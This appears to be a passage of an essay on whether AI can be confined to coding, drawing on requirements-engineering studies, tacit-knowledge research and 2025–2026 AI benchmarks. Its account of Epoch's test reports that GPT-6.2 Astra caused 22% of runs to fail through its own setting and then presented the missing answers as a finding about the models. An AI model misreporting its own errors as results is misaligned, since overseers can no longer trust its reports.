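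Better understanding can lead to changes even when nobody has made a mistake. The customer and the company classed 57% of the specification changes as opportunities to improve on what they had agreed. Many of these opportunities appeared late, though. People discovered 55% of the specification changes during acceptance testing, when users try out a nearly finished system, and that phase accounted for 38% of the cost of all changes.

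Changes also took more time when more parties had to agree to them. The company counted itself as one party and the customer's departments as three others. The median change took 2 days with one party involved, 4 days with two, and 10 days with three or more. Big changes are likely to affect more departments, so these figures don't show that consulting another department adds six days.

The best predictor of how much a requirement changed was the number of other requirements it was connected to, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect). The company's staff expected complex and novel requirements to change the most, but technically complex requirements changed slightly less than others, and the complexity of the customer's business rules had no clear relationship with how much a requirement changed.

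The researchers do not claim that their findings apply to other projects, and it would be a mistake to treat 57% as typical. They studied a single project for a single customer, and some of their measures were one manager's opinion. The company also used a waterfall process, finishing each stage before starting the next, so users had little chance to react to working software until the end. The researchers suggest that early prototypes or development in short rounds might have brought out the changes in vision sooner.

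Nurmuliani and colleagues found lower volatility, at least by count, in one release of a business product with about 180 developers. Of 78 change requests, 42 affected the requirements. They report overall volatility of 6%, peaking at 16.85% in May 2002, when reviewers were finishing with the requirements document. The 6% appears to be a monthly average, because the monthly rates from April to November add up to about 41%. The main causes were market demand, the developers' growing understanding of the product, and company policy. Of the 21 requests that only added requirements, eight were meant to improve the design and two supplied something people had missed. This was also a single case, and the request forms often gave little information about the reason for a change, so the researchers had to infer some causes from other documents and interviews.

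Both studies suggest that a lot of change comes from the work of building the software. This partly supports confinement, because a programmer confined to code will notice some of the gaps in a specification while implementing it. But the programmer will usually have to ask somebody how to fill them.

### Who understands the problem

Older evidence from much larger projects suggests that too few people could answer such questions. For *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988), Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects and concentrated on three problems: the "thin spread of application domain knowledge", fluctuating and conflicting requirements, and breakdowns in communication. According to a C2 Wiki page of the same name, where programmers discuss the study, the systems were mostly military and usually took hundreds of people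 five years or more.

On many of these projects, one or two senior engineers took the main responsibility for the design. On about a third of the projects, one of them had remarkable control over the outcome, and colleagues sometimes said that this person had "saved" the system. These engineers stood out because they understood what the software was for. One interviewee said that somebody had spent "a hundred million dollars to get that knowledge in my head". Designers also needed descriptions of how people would use the system, but customers seldom passed them on.

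These are impressions of military projects in the 1980s, so they don't show how much domain knowledge a small web application needs. Still, the engineers who kept the large projects on course were the ones who knew both the environment and the software.

### Programs that change the setting they serve

Better analysis at the start would not prevent every change. The computer scientist Meir Lehman argued that some programs alter the conditions they were built for. In 1980 he divided programs into three types, which Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) defines as follows:

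- **S-type:** a formal specification defines everything the program has to do. A program that finds a minimum spanning tree is one.
- **P-type:** people can state the problem precisely, but any solution has to approximate the real world. Weather forecasting is a reasonable example.
- **E-type:** the program carries out a human or social activity and is embedded in the world. The clinic's reminders and its payroll program are both of this type.

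Suppose the clinic has always booked 22 patients for 20 appointments because two usually forget. The reminders work, so all 22 turn up and two have to wait an hour. The manager stops overbooking, but then a patient who falls ill leaves an empty slot. The manager now wants patients to be able to cancel by replying to the text, early enough for the receptionist to offer the slot to somebody else. Everyone had understood the original requirement correctly, but meeting it changed how the clinic worked and created a new one.

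Lehman turned this into a law of continuing change. In the 1996 wording in *Laws of Software Evolution*, an E-type program in use must be "continually adapted" or it becomes progressively less satisfactory. The study of the government project can't be used to test this law, because the researchers stopped recording when the company delivered the system. If Lehman is right, their figures leave out a category of change that begins only after delivery.

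An E-type program therefore has no final specification, though each version can have its own. A confined programmer could work on such a program indefinitely if somebody kept sending revised specifications. On the government project, that person would have had to handle four changes a week from four parties who did not always agree.

### Knowledge that stays unspoken

The customer and the company on that project sometimes could not decide whether a change was a new request or the correction of an error. In some of these cases, the customer had expected the system to do something the agreed documents did not mention. The disputed changes took 139.5 days.

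Much of the thinking about such omissions goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "We can know more than we can tell". A person can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. *Triggering Specialised Knowledge in the Software Development Process* quotes a stronger statement from 1962, in which Polanyi calls our personal knowing of a thing "unspecifiable". This is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, which people could not put in a document even if they wanted to.

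Requirements engineers use the term more loosely. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi apply it to anything a customer knows but does not pass on to the analyst who elicits the requirements, for whatever reason. They use a framework by Gervasi and colleagues to distinguish whether the information is relevant to the software, whether the customer can recall it, whether they can express it, whether they have done so, and whether the analyst understood. At the clinic, the need for discretion was relevant, and anybody at the front desk could have explained it in a sentence, but nobody did.

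The framework also sorts knowledge by who is aware of it. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, spoke in 2002 of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Gervasi, Sawyer and colleagues pointed out a fourth combination, the unknown known.

| | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer has told the analyst | Patients should hear about an appointment the day before |
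| Known unknown | The customer has not said it, but the analyst suspects that the customer knows | What the clinic does about cancelled appointments |
| Unknown known | The customer knows it, and the analyst doesn't suspect there is anything to ask about | A message must not name the treatment |
| Unknown unknown | Neither of them knows | A privacy rule will soon require consent |

An analyst can resolve a known unknown by asking a question. An unknown known, which the customer knows but doesn't tell the analyst, is harder to deal with. Customers may withhold it on purpose. A contributor to C2 Wiki notes that users may not want to reveal informal workarounds that exist alongside the official procedures. Customers may also think the information is unimportant, not realize that they know it, or try to explain it and fail.

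The only requirements that no interviewer, human or AI, could elicit are those that people cannot put into words. Someone hiding a workaround can decide to talk about it, and someone who thinks a fact is trivial will usually mention it if asked the right question. Whether a specification could ever be complete therefore depends on how much of what goes unsaid is impossible to say.

### Thirty-four practice interviews

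Ferrari and colleagues found some evidence about this while studying misunderstandings. They simulated 34 elicitation interviews, in which 18 people played customers with ideas for new software. Eleven were experts in fields such as agronomy, medicine and the history of art, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari always played the analyst. Using his notes and the recordings, the researchers collected 232 remarks that he had not understood, had interpreted in more than one way, or had misunderstood at first. They worked out what he had learned by clearing up each one.

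| What Ferrari learned | Software engineers as customers | Domain experts as customers |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated requirement | 59% | 15% |
| An unstated fact about the customer's field | 12% | 61% |
| An unstated goal | 4% | 8% |
| Something that neither of them had known | 16% | 12% |
| Nothing | 9% | 4% |

One customer, an art history expert, wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists, and mentioned that pictures of the paintings were available in photo libraries. Ferrari asked whether the files were in .jpg or .tiff format. There was no digital archive, and many of the pictures existed only on paper. The expert had known this but had not thought it mattered.

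Another customer wanted a windscreen wiper with "tap control". Ferrari assumed that the driver would tap it with a finger, and moved on. Later the customer mentioned not wanting to use their hands, which made no sense until Ferrari learned that the driver would make the tapping sound with their voice. If the customer had not happened to mention hands, Ferrari's first interpretation might have gone into the specification.

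In a third interview, a physician wanted software to predict a patient's disease from the symptoms. The physician and Ferrari agreed that its purpose was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Then the physician described family doctors prescribing the wrong medicine, and Ferrari pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician decided that the main purpose was to help those doctors recognize when a condition might be severe. The physician had apparently not worked out the goal before the conversation, so a better questionnaire could not have collected it.

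Clearing up a confusing remark nearly always taught Ferrari something, but the percentages don't measure how much of the customers' tacit knowledge came out. The sample contains only remarks that confused the analyst at some point, so it leaves out anything the customers never mentioned. The researchers classified the data themselves and warn readers not to draw general conclusions from it. Ferrari had also done earlier research on ambiguity and was probably better than most analysts at spotting it. People playing customers also have less reason to hide things than employees who are worried about their jobs.

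The examples suggest that a good deal of "tacit" knowledge is easy to express. Under the formal definition that Ferrari and colleagues use, knowledge is tacit if the customer cannot properly express it through a particular remark. The art expert could not have conveyed the state of the archives just by mentioning photo libraries, but described it immediately when Ferrari asked about file formats. In most of the paper's examples, the knowledge was missing from the conversation because nobody had yet asked about it.

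### The ship surveyor's gut feeling

Skilled physical work is a better place to look for knowledge that people struggle to put into words. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues studied surveyors at DNV, which inspects and certifies ships. DNV employs about 1,000 surveyors and was replacing the software they use to plan inspections and report problems. Its developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested new features with some of them by video call every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, three of them surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours accompanying seven surveyors at work.

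A few minutes after boarding a ship, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for use in explosive surroundings, and found numerous problems. The surveyor attributed the decision to experience and a "gut feeling", and found it impossible to describe this knowledge to the developers. The surveyor said it could only come from years of practice, and others told the researchers the same.

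This is the closest thing in these studies to Polanyi's unspecifiable knowledge, although even here people could specify some of it. The researchers list several of the clues surveyors notice, including the freshness of the paint, the tidiness of the deck and signs of stress in the crew. Nobody could write down how to combine these clues into a decision to start with the lights.

The developers had also missed things that were easy to describe. A surveyor who comes aboard normally has coffee with the captain and negotiates what to inspect that day. They often look at drawings and checklists together, sometimes on the surveyor's screen. A captain who gets on with the surveyor is more willing to have hatches opened and maintenance work stopped. The surveyors regarded all this as an informal part of the job and didn't think the developers needed to hear about it, so the developers didn't know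 their software was used in these meetings.

There were also problems that neither group had recognized. Surveyors were supposed to enter their findings into the program during the inspection, but their only free moments were short, unpredictable breaks, such as waiting for the crew to measure the gas in a tank. Entering a finding meant working through a long series of menus, so they took photographs or made notes by hand instead. In interviews, surveyors had simplified their account of the work and left such details out.

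Sporsem and colleagues conclude that even a few days of observation would have been worth the cost to DNV. That seems right, but the study does not show that interviews would have failed. The researchers interviewed only three surveyors, and an interviewer who thought to ask what happens in the first half hour aboard would probably have heard about the coffee.

The gut feeling may also matter less to the specification than it first appears. DNV's program has to let surveyors inspect things in whatever order they choose, and any surveyor could have stated that requirement. The program does not have to decide which lights to check. A specification needs the content of an expert's judgment only when the software must make that judgment itself.

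*Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* describes a project of that more difficult kind, which aimed to find early signs of dementia in records of how people use their computers. The researchers held workshops with experts, followed by a questionnaire. They had problems with terminology, found only limited agreement among the experts, and ended up with a partial model of the signs. Where experts disagree, there may be nobody who has the missing knowledge, in which case even a perfect interviewer could not obtain it.

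Sawyer and Stone (2006), in *Identifying Tacit Knowledge-Based Requirements*, point out that some requirements have no clear source, yet the people involved insist they are necessary. Sawyer and Stone think such requirements probably rest on tacit knowledge, and they built a tool that works backwards from a requirement to the records of earlier discussions. A programmer who saw only the specification might reasonably take such a requirement for a leftover and suggest dropping it.

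### How prototypes bring out both kinds

Brooks recommended prototypes for clients who do not know what they want. Prototypes can help, in different ways, with requirements people have not stated and with those they cannot state.

If somebody has simply not mentioned a requirement, a prototype that violates it can bring it out. Suppose the clinic's programmer shows the receptionist a sample text that names the patient's treatment. Even without having thought about privacy beforehand, the receptionist objects at once and can explain why, so the programmer can write the rule down.

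If somebody cannot express a requirement, a prototype lets them judge examples instead. The receptionist may be unable to define a message that is firm without being rude, but can read five versions and reject three. The programmer then has to guess what the two acceptable ones have in common, write some more, and see whether the receptionist agrees. This never produces a complete statement of what the receptionist knows, but it can produce messages that the receptionist is happy with, which may be all the clinic needs. *Linguistic Problems with Requirements and Knowledge Elicitation* claims that nobody can ever make requirements fully explicit, and favours representations of a system that people can experience over abstract descriptions on paper. That claim goes further than the interviews and the DNV study can support, but the advice is sensible even if only some requirements cannot be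 made fully explicit.

Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) are less enthusiastic about prototypes. In *Requirements Elicitation*, they compare the main elicitation techniques and rate prototypes as having "limited potential" for finding both unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. They recommend open-ended interview questions for both, and say that observation can turn up unknown knowns by luck. They also say that prototypes and scenarios reduce ambiguity by giving people something concrete to discuss.

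The two projects that had working software to show help explain this low rating. On the government project, half of the changes in vision came from demonstrations and reviews, so showing people the work clearly helped. DNV's surveyors also tried working features repeatedly, but on video calls, where they could take as long as they liked over the menus. A prototype reveals only what its users have occasion to notice. An AI confined to code could build one, but somebody else would have to show it to people and report what happened. At DNV, that would have meant taking it aboard a ship and having a surveyor try it beside a tank with only a few minutes to spare.

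## How much of the essential part AI systems can do

According to premise 4, AI automates only the accidental part of software work. GPT-6.2 Astra's work on the minimum spanning tree is a counterexample, but the AI had a complete statement of the problem. Premise 4 might still be true of ordinary software, where customers change their minds and leave things out. Several groups have tested something close to this since 2025, mostly by giving AI agents short or incomplete instructions.

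### Missing ability and missing information

Shaw describes visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. Operators could watch data from the whole plant there, but the room gave them less control than the company expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a whiff of oil or a change in the sound of a machine as they walked around. In the control room they were as skilled as ever, but they no longer had that information.

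An AI can fail for the same reason. If the clinic never tells a coding agent about a house rule and the agent breaks it, the agent has done no worse than a new employee would. So it helps to ask whether a capable newcomer with the same documents and the same chance to ask questions would have succeeded. If so, the agent lacked an ability, and otherwise it lacked information.

| Gap in the clinic's specification | What would settle it | What it means if the agent misses it |
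|---|---|---|
| Patients with Monday appointments get no text | Comparing the sending days with the appointment table | Missing ability |
| The text should not name the treatment | General knowledge about medical privacy | Mostly missing ability |
| A new privacy rule starts next month | News from outside the clinic | Missing information |
| Monday's texts could go out on Friday or Sunday | A decision by the manager | Missing ability, if the agent could have asked and didn't |

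In the last row, the answer doesn't exist until the manager decides. An agent can at most notice that there is a choice and bring it to somebody.

Shaw makes a related distinction between implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, and tacit context, which is undocumented and which people are often not conscious of. (This sense of "tacit" is narrower than the one in "tacit requirement".) An agent misses implicit context because it lacks the ability to infer it, but usually misses tacit context because it lacks information. Shaw argues that much of both is absent from the data AI systems learn from.

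Experiments can separate the effect of better information from the effect of greater ability. If the same agent succeeds once researchers give it the missing information, the improvement comes from the information. If a better model succeeds with the same material, the improvement comes from ability, unless the model picked up the missing facts in training.

### Coding tasks with information removed

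In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the first method. They took SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source projects with tests for checking each fix, and made a version in which the reports leave out necessary information. They then tested whether models could detect that information was missing, ask a targeted question and use the answer.

Suppose the clinic's receptionist reports only that "the reminders are wrong". An agent should notice that this could mean the texts are late, badly worded or going to the wrong people. It would then do better to ask "Which patient got a wrong text, and what did it say?" than "Can you give more details?" If the receptionist answers that a man received the reminder for his wife's appointment, the agent still has to work out that the couple share a phone number, and change the program accordingly.

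Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that models that could interact with the user did up to 74% better than models that could not. If that is a relative gain, an agent that fixed 30 problems out of 100 without asking would fix up to about 52 with answers. So missing information caused much of the failure, and the models could use the information once they had it. But the study also found "critical gaps" in how models dealt with missing information. An agent that guesses when it could ask lacks an ability as well as information, even though one question would have solved its problem.

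The 74% is the largest gain reported in the paper, which first appeared in February 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current agents can't do. The original reports are also public, so a model that saw them in training could fill some gaps from memory, which it could not do with the clinic's private code.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) focuses on a single round of questions. It measures how much different types of information affect whether an agent completes a software task, considers which questions users can answer, and uses the results to train a model to ask better questions. A question is useful only if the user can answer it and the answer would change the outcome. Suppose one answer would raise the agent's chance of success by 40 percentage points, but only one clinic manager in ten could give it. Asking would raise the chance of success by 4 points on average. If nine managers in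 ten could answer another question, and the answer would add 15 points, asking it would add 13.5 points on average, so the agent should ask that one first.

The same paper mentions other methods, including some that model the user's state of mind and some that weigh success at the task against the burden on the user. Researchers are therefore treating asking good questions as a trainable skill, and an agent trained in these ways has to predict people as well as code.

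*The Specification Paradox*, by Sirqueira and Faciroli, cites an older experiment on regulatory compliance that allows a direct comparison of the effects of information and ability. In the experiment, models analysed either isolated sentences or whole paragraphs.

| Model | Accuracy with isolated sentences | Accuracy with whole paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 41% | 81% |
| Mixtral | 33% | 69% |
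| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 63% |

Giving GPT-4 whole paragraphs instead of sentences cut its error rate from 59% to 19%. GPT-4 did 18 points better than GPT-3.5 when both had paragraphs, but GPT-3.5 with paragraphs easily beat GPT-4 with sentences. All three models tested are now obsolete, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for current ones. The experiment still shows that a model can score far below its ability when a test leaves out context.

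### Asking about a task and eliciting requirements

Answering a question about a problem report is much easier than explaining what software you need. In *Ambig-SWE*, the missing facts had been in the original reports, so there was a definite answer to find. In Ferrari and colleagues' practice interviews, the physician had not settled on the software's main purpose.

Some of what Ferrari did looks well within reach of a current model, such as asking the art expert a routine technical question about file formats. The "tap control" misunderstanding was harder to catch because his first interpretation was sensible. An AI interviewer would have to keep checking its earlier interpretations against everything the customer said afterwards.

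None of this shows that an AI could do the whole job, and tests of clarifying questions can't show it either. A fair comparison would randomly assign customers to an AI or a human analyst, build the software from each set of requirements, and record what the customers then asked to change. Counting the requirements each analyst collected would not be enough, because an AI can easily produce a long list of plausible requirements, and a customer may approve them all without wanting many of them.

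An AI that did well in such interviews could still lack information. If it could only exchange messages with DNV's ship surveyors, it wouldn't learn about the coffee with the captain unless a surveyor mentioned it or the AI thought to ask. A human analyst working by email would be in the same position.

### Changes that a maintainer would merge

A program can pass its tests and still be unfit for a real project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR experiments in which models that scored well on older benchmarks often wrote changes that human maintainers would not accept. Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether maintainers would accept a model's changes. For the first version, released in June 2026, maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench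 Pro, an earlier benchmark, so agents have to infer the remaining requirements from the material a human contributor would have, including written testing and style guidelines.

The graders check more than whether the program works. For example, they can run the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes before the repair does not detect the problem.

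One task concerns a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a single function that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages, and then use it for every warning. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines to standard error directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each would end up there. The maintainer would therefore refuse to merge the agent's change.

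The agent's instructions were to put all warning logs into the function, so it had the information it needed and seems to have failed for lack of ability. But the failure may not concern the essential part. Choosing between two ways of printing the same text seems accidental by Brooks's definition, although the maintainer cares about the choice because the program will change, and Brooks counts changeability as an essential property. FrontierCode's criteria also cover plainly accidental matters such as formatting. A low score therefore does not measure how much essential work an agent can do.

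Version 2.0, released in October, puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting conditions for correctness that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code. If a bug report describes a problem in one part of the program and the same problem exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. Reference solutions in 2.0 change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria.

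| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

All the models had the same instructions and code, so missing information can't explain most of the differences between them. Opus 5.5 scored almost 28 points more than Kimi K3 on version 2.0, and at least that much of Kimi's shortfall probably reflects a lack of ability. The best score has already risen to 49.1%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

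Fable's 49.1% is an average score, so it doesn't measure the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A solution scores zero if it fails a blocking criterion, and one that passes them all can still lose marks for quality. For example, an agent that scores zero on 40 tasks out of 100 and averages 82% on the other 60 has a score of 0.6 × 82%, or about 49%. Since no solution can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable's solutions must have passed every blocking criterion, and the share is probably higher.

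It is hard to tell how much of the remaining shortfall comes from missing information. Lu and colleagues had researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair, but they report no score for a competent programmer who is new to the project. We need that comparison because a long-time maintainer may think something is obvious from the code when it isn't. Cognition also sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the research organisation Epoch AI, which reviews other people's benchmarks, labels that version "Not enough info".

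Missing information may matter more in private companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from companies' private code, such as calculating taxes or billing. Every company has its own rules and ways of writing code, which the agent has to work out. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts by eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. If the attempts were divided evenly among the tasks, going from never succeeding to always succeeding on just one task would raise a score by 10 points. An agent could learn some of a company's rules from its code, but others may be known only to the billing department, and a new employee who could not ask anyone would get those wrong too.

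### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI tried to reduce this problem by giving models roughly the context that a new employee gets. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from the organisation's work, including short research reports, interactive data tools and experiment designs. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task with no human help.

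*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

Two of the failures are hard to blame on missing information. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra itself set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A careful newcomer would have checked the limit before drawing conclusions. In the other failure, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

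The chart is especially relevant because examples are one of the main ways to pass on knowledge that people can't put into words. An agent that learns poorly from examples would struggle to write reminders in the right tone, even if the clinic's receptionist was willing to judge its drafts.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness is clearly one of ability,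 because the better work was available for comparison, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an agent will check its own designs.

These results give some support to a weak version of premise 4. The models Epoch tested did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at anything that needed broader judgement. But Fable 5.2 scored 82%, against 65% for the leading models a month earlier. Assuming both rounds used the same tasks and standards, we would not expect that rise if AI had stopped at a fixed boundary. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, the average score will understate how much of the job AI can do.

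The comparison with employees isn't quite fair either, because new employees seldom get everything right on the first attempt without help, and they improve when colleagues correct them. Most of Epoch's tasks also aren't software development, though designing an informative experiment resembles deciding what software to build, since both require choosing a goal before there is a correct answer.

Scores on paid freelance work are lower but also rising. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a benchmark of projects, including web applications, architecture and video. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Some of that gain may come from the software around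 the model, which the testers improved at the same time.

### Whether AI leaves essential complexity untouched

Recent software engineering papers often state premise 4 as though it were an established result. Sirqueira and Faciroli write that language models do not independently negotiate requirements, infer an organisation's implicit objectives or resolve conflicts between the people involved, but they cite no experiment for this. The evidence they offer elsewhere addresses other questions. One review covers 39 studies published between 2014 and 2024, mostly about productivity. An eye-tracking study found that developers put a lot of mental effort into understanding and correcting generated code, but it does not show whether an AI could have done that work instead.

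Sirqueira and Faciroli's most relevant evidence is the experiment with sentences and paragraphs, but it doesn't support premise 4. GPT-4's accuracy roughly doubled when it was given more text, which suggests that models fail at interpretation partly because people give them too little context. This makes good specifications valuable, as Sirqueira and Faciroli rightly say, but people don't necessarily have to write them. An agent that could read the rest of the regulations, or ask a compliance officer, might get the same benefit.

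*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* comes closer to restating Brooks. Its introduction summarizes *No Silver Bullet* and then asserts that generative AI does not remove the burden of understanding what the people involved want. The study analyses talks, interviews, posts and papers by prominent figures in AI and software. Its author treats these public statements as evidence of how people describe the change, not as proof of what the technology can do, so the paper is not evidence that AI cannot do essential work.

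Shaw cites better evidence from several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference, in which researchers used AI to work out the design of existing programs from their code. The AI systems mostly recovered the modules and the connections between them, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. Shaw's explanation is that the reasons for a design are often only in people's heads. If so, the systems lacked information, and a human engineer with only the code might not have done much better.

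Shaw also endorses the stronger view that creating meaningful abstractions of complex systems is "uniquely human". The minimum spanning tree algorithm counts against this, although a single algorithm is not a complex system. Defending the claim on that ground makes it depend on how large and untidy the problem is, and AI systems are getting better at larger problems.

So premise 4 is false as stated. In these results, AI does well when somebody has defined the problem, whether the work is accidental, like moving a program to another language, or essential, like inventing an algorithm. It is less reliable when the problem is open-ended, and the best models in late 2026 still make mistakes there that a competent employee would catch. Elicitation matters most to the argument about confinement, but the tests of clarifying questions cover only the easiest part of it.

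The two causes of failure also need different remedies. If an agent lacks an ability, its owners can keep it confined and wait for a better model, but if it lacks information, a better model may only notice sooner that it needs to ask. Somebody then has to write the information down for the agent or let it look for itself. Shaw mentions Unblocked, a tool that tries to reconstruct a software project's context from fragments of notes and conversations, and needs access to all of the project's internal discussions to do so.

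## Whether people keep the essential part or AI is drawn into it

If people always write down what a coding agent needs to know, they keep the essential part of software work, and the agent can stay confined to code. If they find it quicker to let the agent look for itself, they gradually draw it into the essential part. The outcome therefore depends on how people choose to divide the work as well as on what AI can do. The clinic, for example, could have an agent that is good at interviewing receptionists and still prefer to send a person.

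"Keeping the essential part" is also ambiguous, because it can mean making the decisions or doing the work behind them. The clinic's manager can choose between Friday and Sunday in a minute. A programmer might need a day to notice that Monday's patients get no text, find out whether anyone could answer replies on a Sunday, and work out what to do about public holidays. The manager could keep making every decision while an AI did that day's work. The work matters more to whether an AI can be confined to code, because it brings the AI into contact with the receptionist, the patients and their records.

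### Why people might keep it

The most durable reason for people to keep the essential part is that the goals belong to them. An agent may correctly predict that the manager will choose Friday, but the prediction is correct only because the manager would choose it. The manager therefore has a permanent role, though perhaps a small one, since an agent could still do the day's work that leads up to the decision.

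People are also liable for the result. If a reminder reveals a patient's treatment, the patient will complain to the clinic, and a regulator can fine the clinic but not the coding agent. Managers who must answer for a program therefore have good reason to care what it does. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* predicts "bounded autonomy", in which people set the goals, the constraints and the evidence they will accept, and agents write, test and repair code within those limits. The prediction is based on published research and public statements by prominent figures, so it is better evidence of what the field expects than of what companies will do. Liability also has a weakness as a safeguard, because it gives people a reason to sign off on work, which they can do without understanding it.

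Another reason people may keep the essential part is that they know things nobody has recorded. In a talk transcribed on Conffab, the speaker takes it as settled that AI is better than people at writing individual functions. The speaker describes software engineering as joining a company, discovering 35 million lines of PHP code and having to change some of them, and thinks people are still clearly better at looking at a system in a much wider context. Unrecorded knowledge is probably the least durable of the reasons, because a company can record its meetings and give an agent the transcripts, which contain some of that knowledge.

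### Writing the specification first

The most deliberate attempt to keep people in charge of the essential part is specification-first development, in which people write and maintain the specification and an agent generates the code from it. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, describes a general shift from writing code to specifying, verifying and architecting systems. At the clinic, the method would go like this:

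1. The manager and the programmer write down what the program must do, including constraints and exceptions. Patients get one text on the working day before each appointment, and no text may name a treatment.
2. They add acceptance criteria that somebody can test. For an appointment on Monday 14 December, the text must go out at ten o'clock on Friday 11 December.
3. They review the specification before any code exists.
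4. The agent plans the program, writes the code and the tests, and revises until the tests pass.
5. People check the result against the criteria and try it at the front desk.
6. When a requirement changes, they edit the specification and have the agent bring the code into line with it.

Sirqueira and Faciroli say the review in step 3 is worth the effort because any mistake it misses will appear in the code, the tests and the documentation, and people will have to correct all three. They also point out a new danger in step 6. Programmers used to be able to leave documents out of date because the code was the real record of what the program did. Now, if the clinic closes its second site and nobody updates the specification, the agent may follow it and produce a program that still sends patients there.

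This method gives an AI programmer almost exactly the boundary that Jackson and Zave described, as long as people write the specification. Some tools only partly meet that condition. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both introduced in 2025, have the AI draft the specification from a short description, and the user reviews and corrects the draft. Suppose the manager types "text patients the day before their appointment" and gets back twenty numbered statements. The manager supplied one of them. The other nineteen may be sensible, and it helps to see them written out before anyone builds the program, but the AI has proposed most of the requirements, and the manager's job is to edit them.

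### How much people still steer at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published one of the few figures on how much of the work people still do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, assesses AI's part in the company's own research and development. It found that AI was automating some components while people remained involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the whole process. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

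About 12 of every 100 changes went through without a person steering or contributing, at a company with some of the best models in the world. This is strong evidence that AI has not already taken over the job. It is weaker evidence that people are keeping the essential part, because the other 88% combines very different kinds of help. A researcher who decides which experiment to run is steering, and so is an engineer who tells an agent to try again after a test fails for a trivial reason. Counting changes also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new design. The share involving people could fall to 50% because agents had taken over many routine repairs, while people still made every important choice. It could also stay at 88% while people's contributions shrank to a sentence each.

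DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and enhance its successors. Such help is compatible with the 88%, since a scientist who gets help is still involved. His account is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration. Perhaps things changed in the autumn, or the report used a stricter standard than an executive would in an interview.

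### How faster coding raises the reward for automating the rest

The case for AI being drawn into the essential part begins with the 100-hour project that a tool cut to 55 hours by making the accidental half ten times faster. Essential work now takes 50 of those 55 hours, so it is the part most worth speeding up next.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per project | 100 | 55 |
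| Essential share of those hours | 50% | 91% |
| Gain from halving the essential hours | 1.33 times | 1.83 times |
| Gain from halving the accidental hours | 1.33 times | 1.05 times |

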